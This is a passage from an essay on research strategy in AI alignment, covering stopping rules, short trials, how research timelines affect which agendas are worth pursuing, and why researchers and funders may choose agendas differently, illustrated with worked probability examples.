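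Researchers have a good statistical reason to decide beforehand which result would make them stop, though neither Perez nor Olah asks them to. Suppose an idea is worthless, but each month's experiment has a 5% chance of looking good by luck. Someone who keeps going until something looks good has a 46% chance of a false success within a year. The researchers who tested SAEs as detectors described being misled by promising results in much this way.

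A stopping rule for self-other overlap might end the project after three months unless the method clearly beats training on honest answers. The researchers should also write down what would make them try again, such as access to a larger model. Then, if a good idea fails because something it needs isn't available yet, the project is only paused, and someone else can tell when to restart it.

Short trials can save a lot of time even when they are often wrong. Suppose that five of 100 ideas are good, and that it takes a year to find out for certain whether an idea is good. Testing all 100 takes 1,200 months, or 240 for each good idea. Now suppose that a one-month trial passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. Running the trial on all 100 ideas takes 100 months and passes four good ideas and 19 bad ones. Testing those 23 for a year each brings the total to 376 months, or 94 for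 each good idea found. But the trial wrongly rejects the fifth good idea, and if the ideas rejected this way tend to be slow and unusual, the field will keep missing ideas of that kind.

### Slow ideas and short deadlines

A deadline changes which ideas are worth trying. Soares guessed that, at the pace of the previous decade, some of the foundational research he favours would take a century to explain minds well enough to align them. He hoped that fifty people might do much better than the three to six then working on it. The LessWrong post *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* says that a theory that is too general may arrive too late, while work too closely tied to current systems may not be enough. It recommends the narrowest project that would still be enough, though people disagree about what is enough for the same reasons they disagree about agendas.

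Vladimir_Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that slow research agendas can keep much of their value because AI systems may be able to finish them. Even an incomplete theory would give people something specific to ask those systems to work on, so people would rely less on the systems' own judgement about what to study.

Whether early human work matters can depend on when AI speeds up research. Suppose an agenda needs 35 years of work at the present pace and nine years are left. If AI does research at ten times the human pace for the last three years, it contributes 30 years of work. Humans contribute six in the years before, which is just enough for the agenda to succeed, and without their work it would have failed. If AI reaches that pace only two years before the deadline, the total is 27 years and the agenda fails anyway. If it does so four years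 before, AI can finish the work alone. On these assumptions, early work decides the outcome only if AI reaches that pace within a fairly narrow range of dates, though early work may also help by showing the AI which problem to solve.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether anyone would give AI such work. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that if the leaders of AI companies do not respect an agenda, their AI researchers are unlikely to pursue it, so supporters should try to make it credible now. He also suggested leaving projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering is cheap. Wentworth replied that outsiders could use the models that companies sell. Another reader answered that the companies would still have far more computing power. By late 2026 they also had unreleased models stronger than the ones they sold, which makes Wentworth's reply less reassuring. A different critic thought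 that short timelines make slow research about ten times less useful, and suspected that its supporters were looking for reasons to carry on.

That estimate is only a guess, but even a tenfold loss doesn't necessarily settle the matter, because nobody knows the deadline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much a given strategy would achieve under it. Suppose short and long timelines are equally likely, a quick project is worth 3 units if time is short and 1 if it is long, and a slow project is worth nothing if time is short and 5 if it is long. The slow project then has the higher average value, 2.5 against 2. If the chance of a short timeline rises to 60%, the quick project has the higher average, 2.2 against 2.

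### Why a researcher and a funder may choose differently

Soares thinks each of the agendas he respects will probably fail, but says he would be much more hopeful about a hundred largely unrelated ones with two hundred people working on them. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87%. A funder could reasonably pay for all hundred, but each researcher would still have a 98% chance of working on one that failed. And if all the agendas relied on one assumption with an even chance of being true, the chance that any would succeed could not exceed 50%, however many the funder supported.

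Researchers also cannot divide their time among agendas as easily as a funder can divide money. Perez advises junior researchers not to split their time between projects, because learning the background takes up so much of it. He thinks a beginner who works 20 hours a week on a project may contribute almost nothing. Olah says people are much less effective on problems they do not find exciting. A researcher may therefore be right to choose an agenda that a funder would rank tenth if it suits an unusual skill or a strong interest, or to avoid the one ranked first if they need a publishable result within a year.

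A funder can change some of these incentives. Researchers who lose their income when a trial fails have a strong reason to ignore their own stopping rule. A funder who wants honest trials of unlikely ideas should promise in advance to pay for the whole trial, publish the result either way, and support the researcher long enough afterwards for them to find another project.
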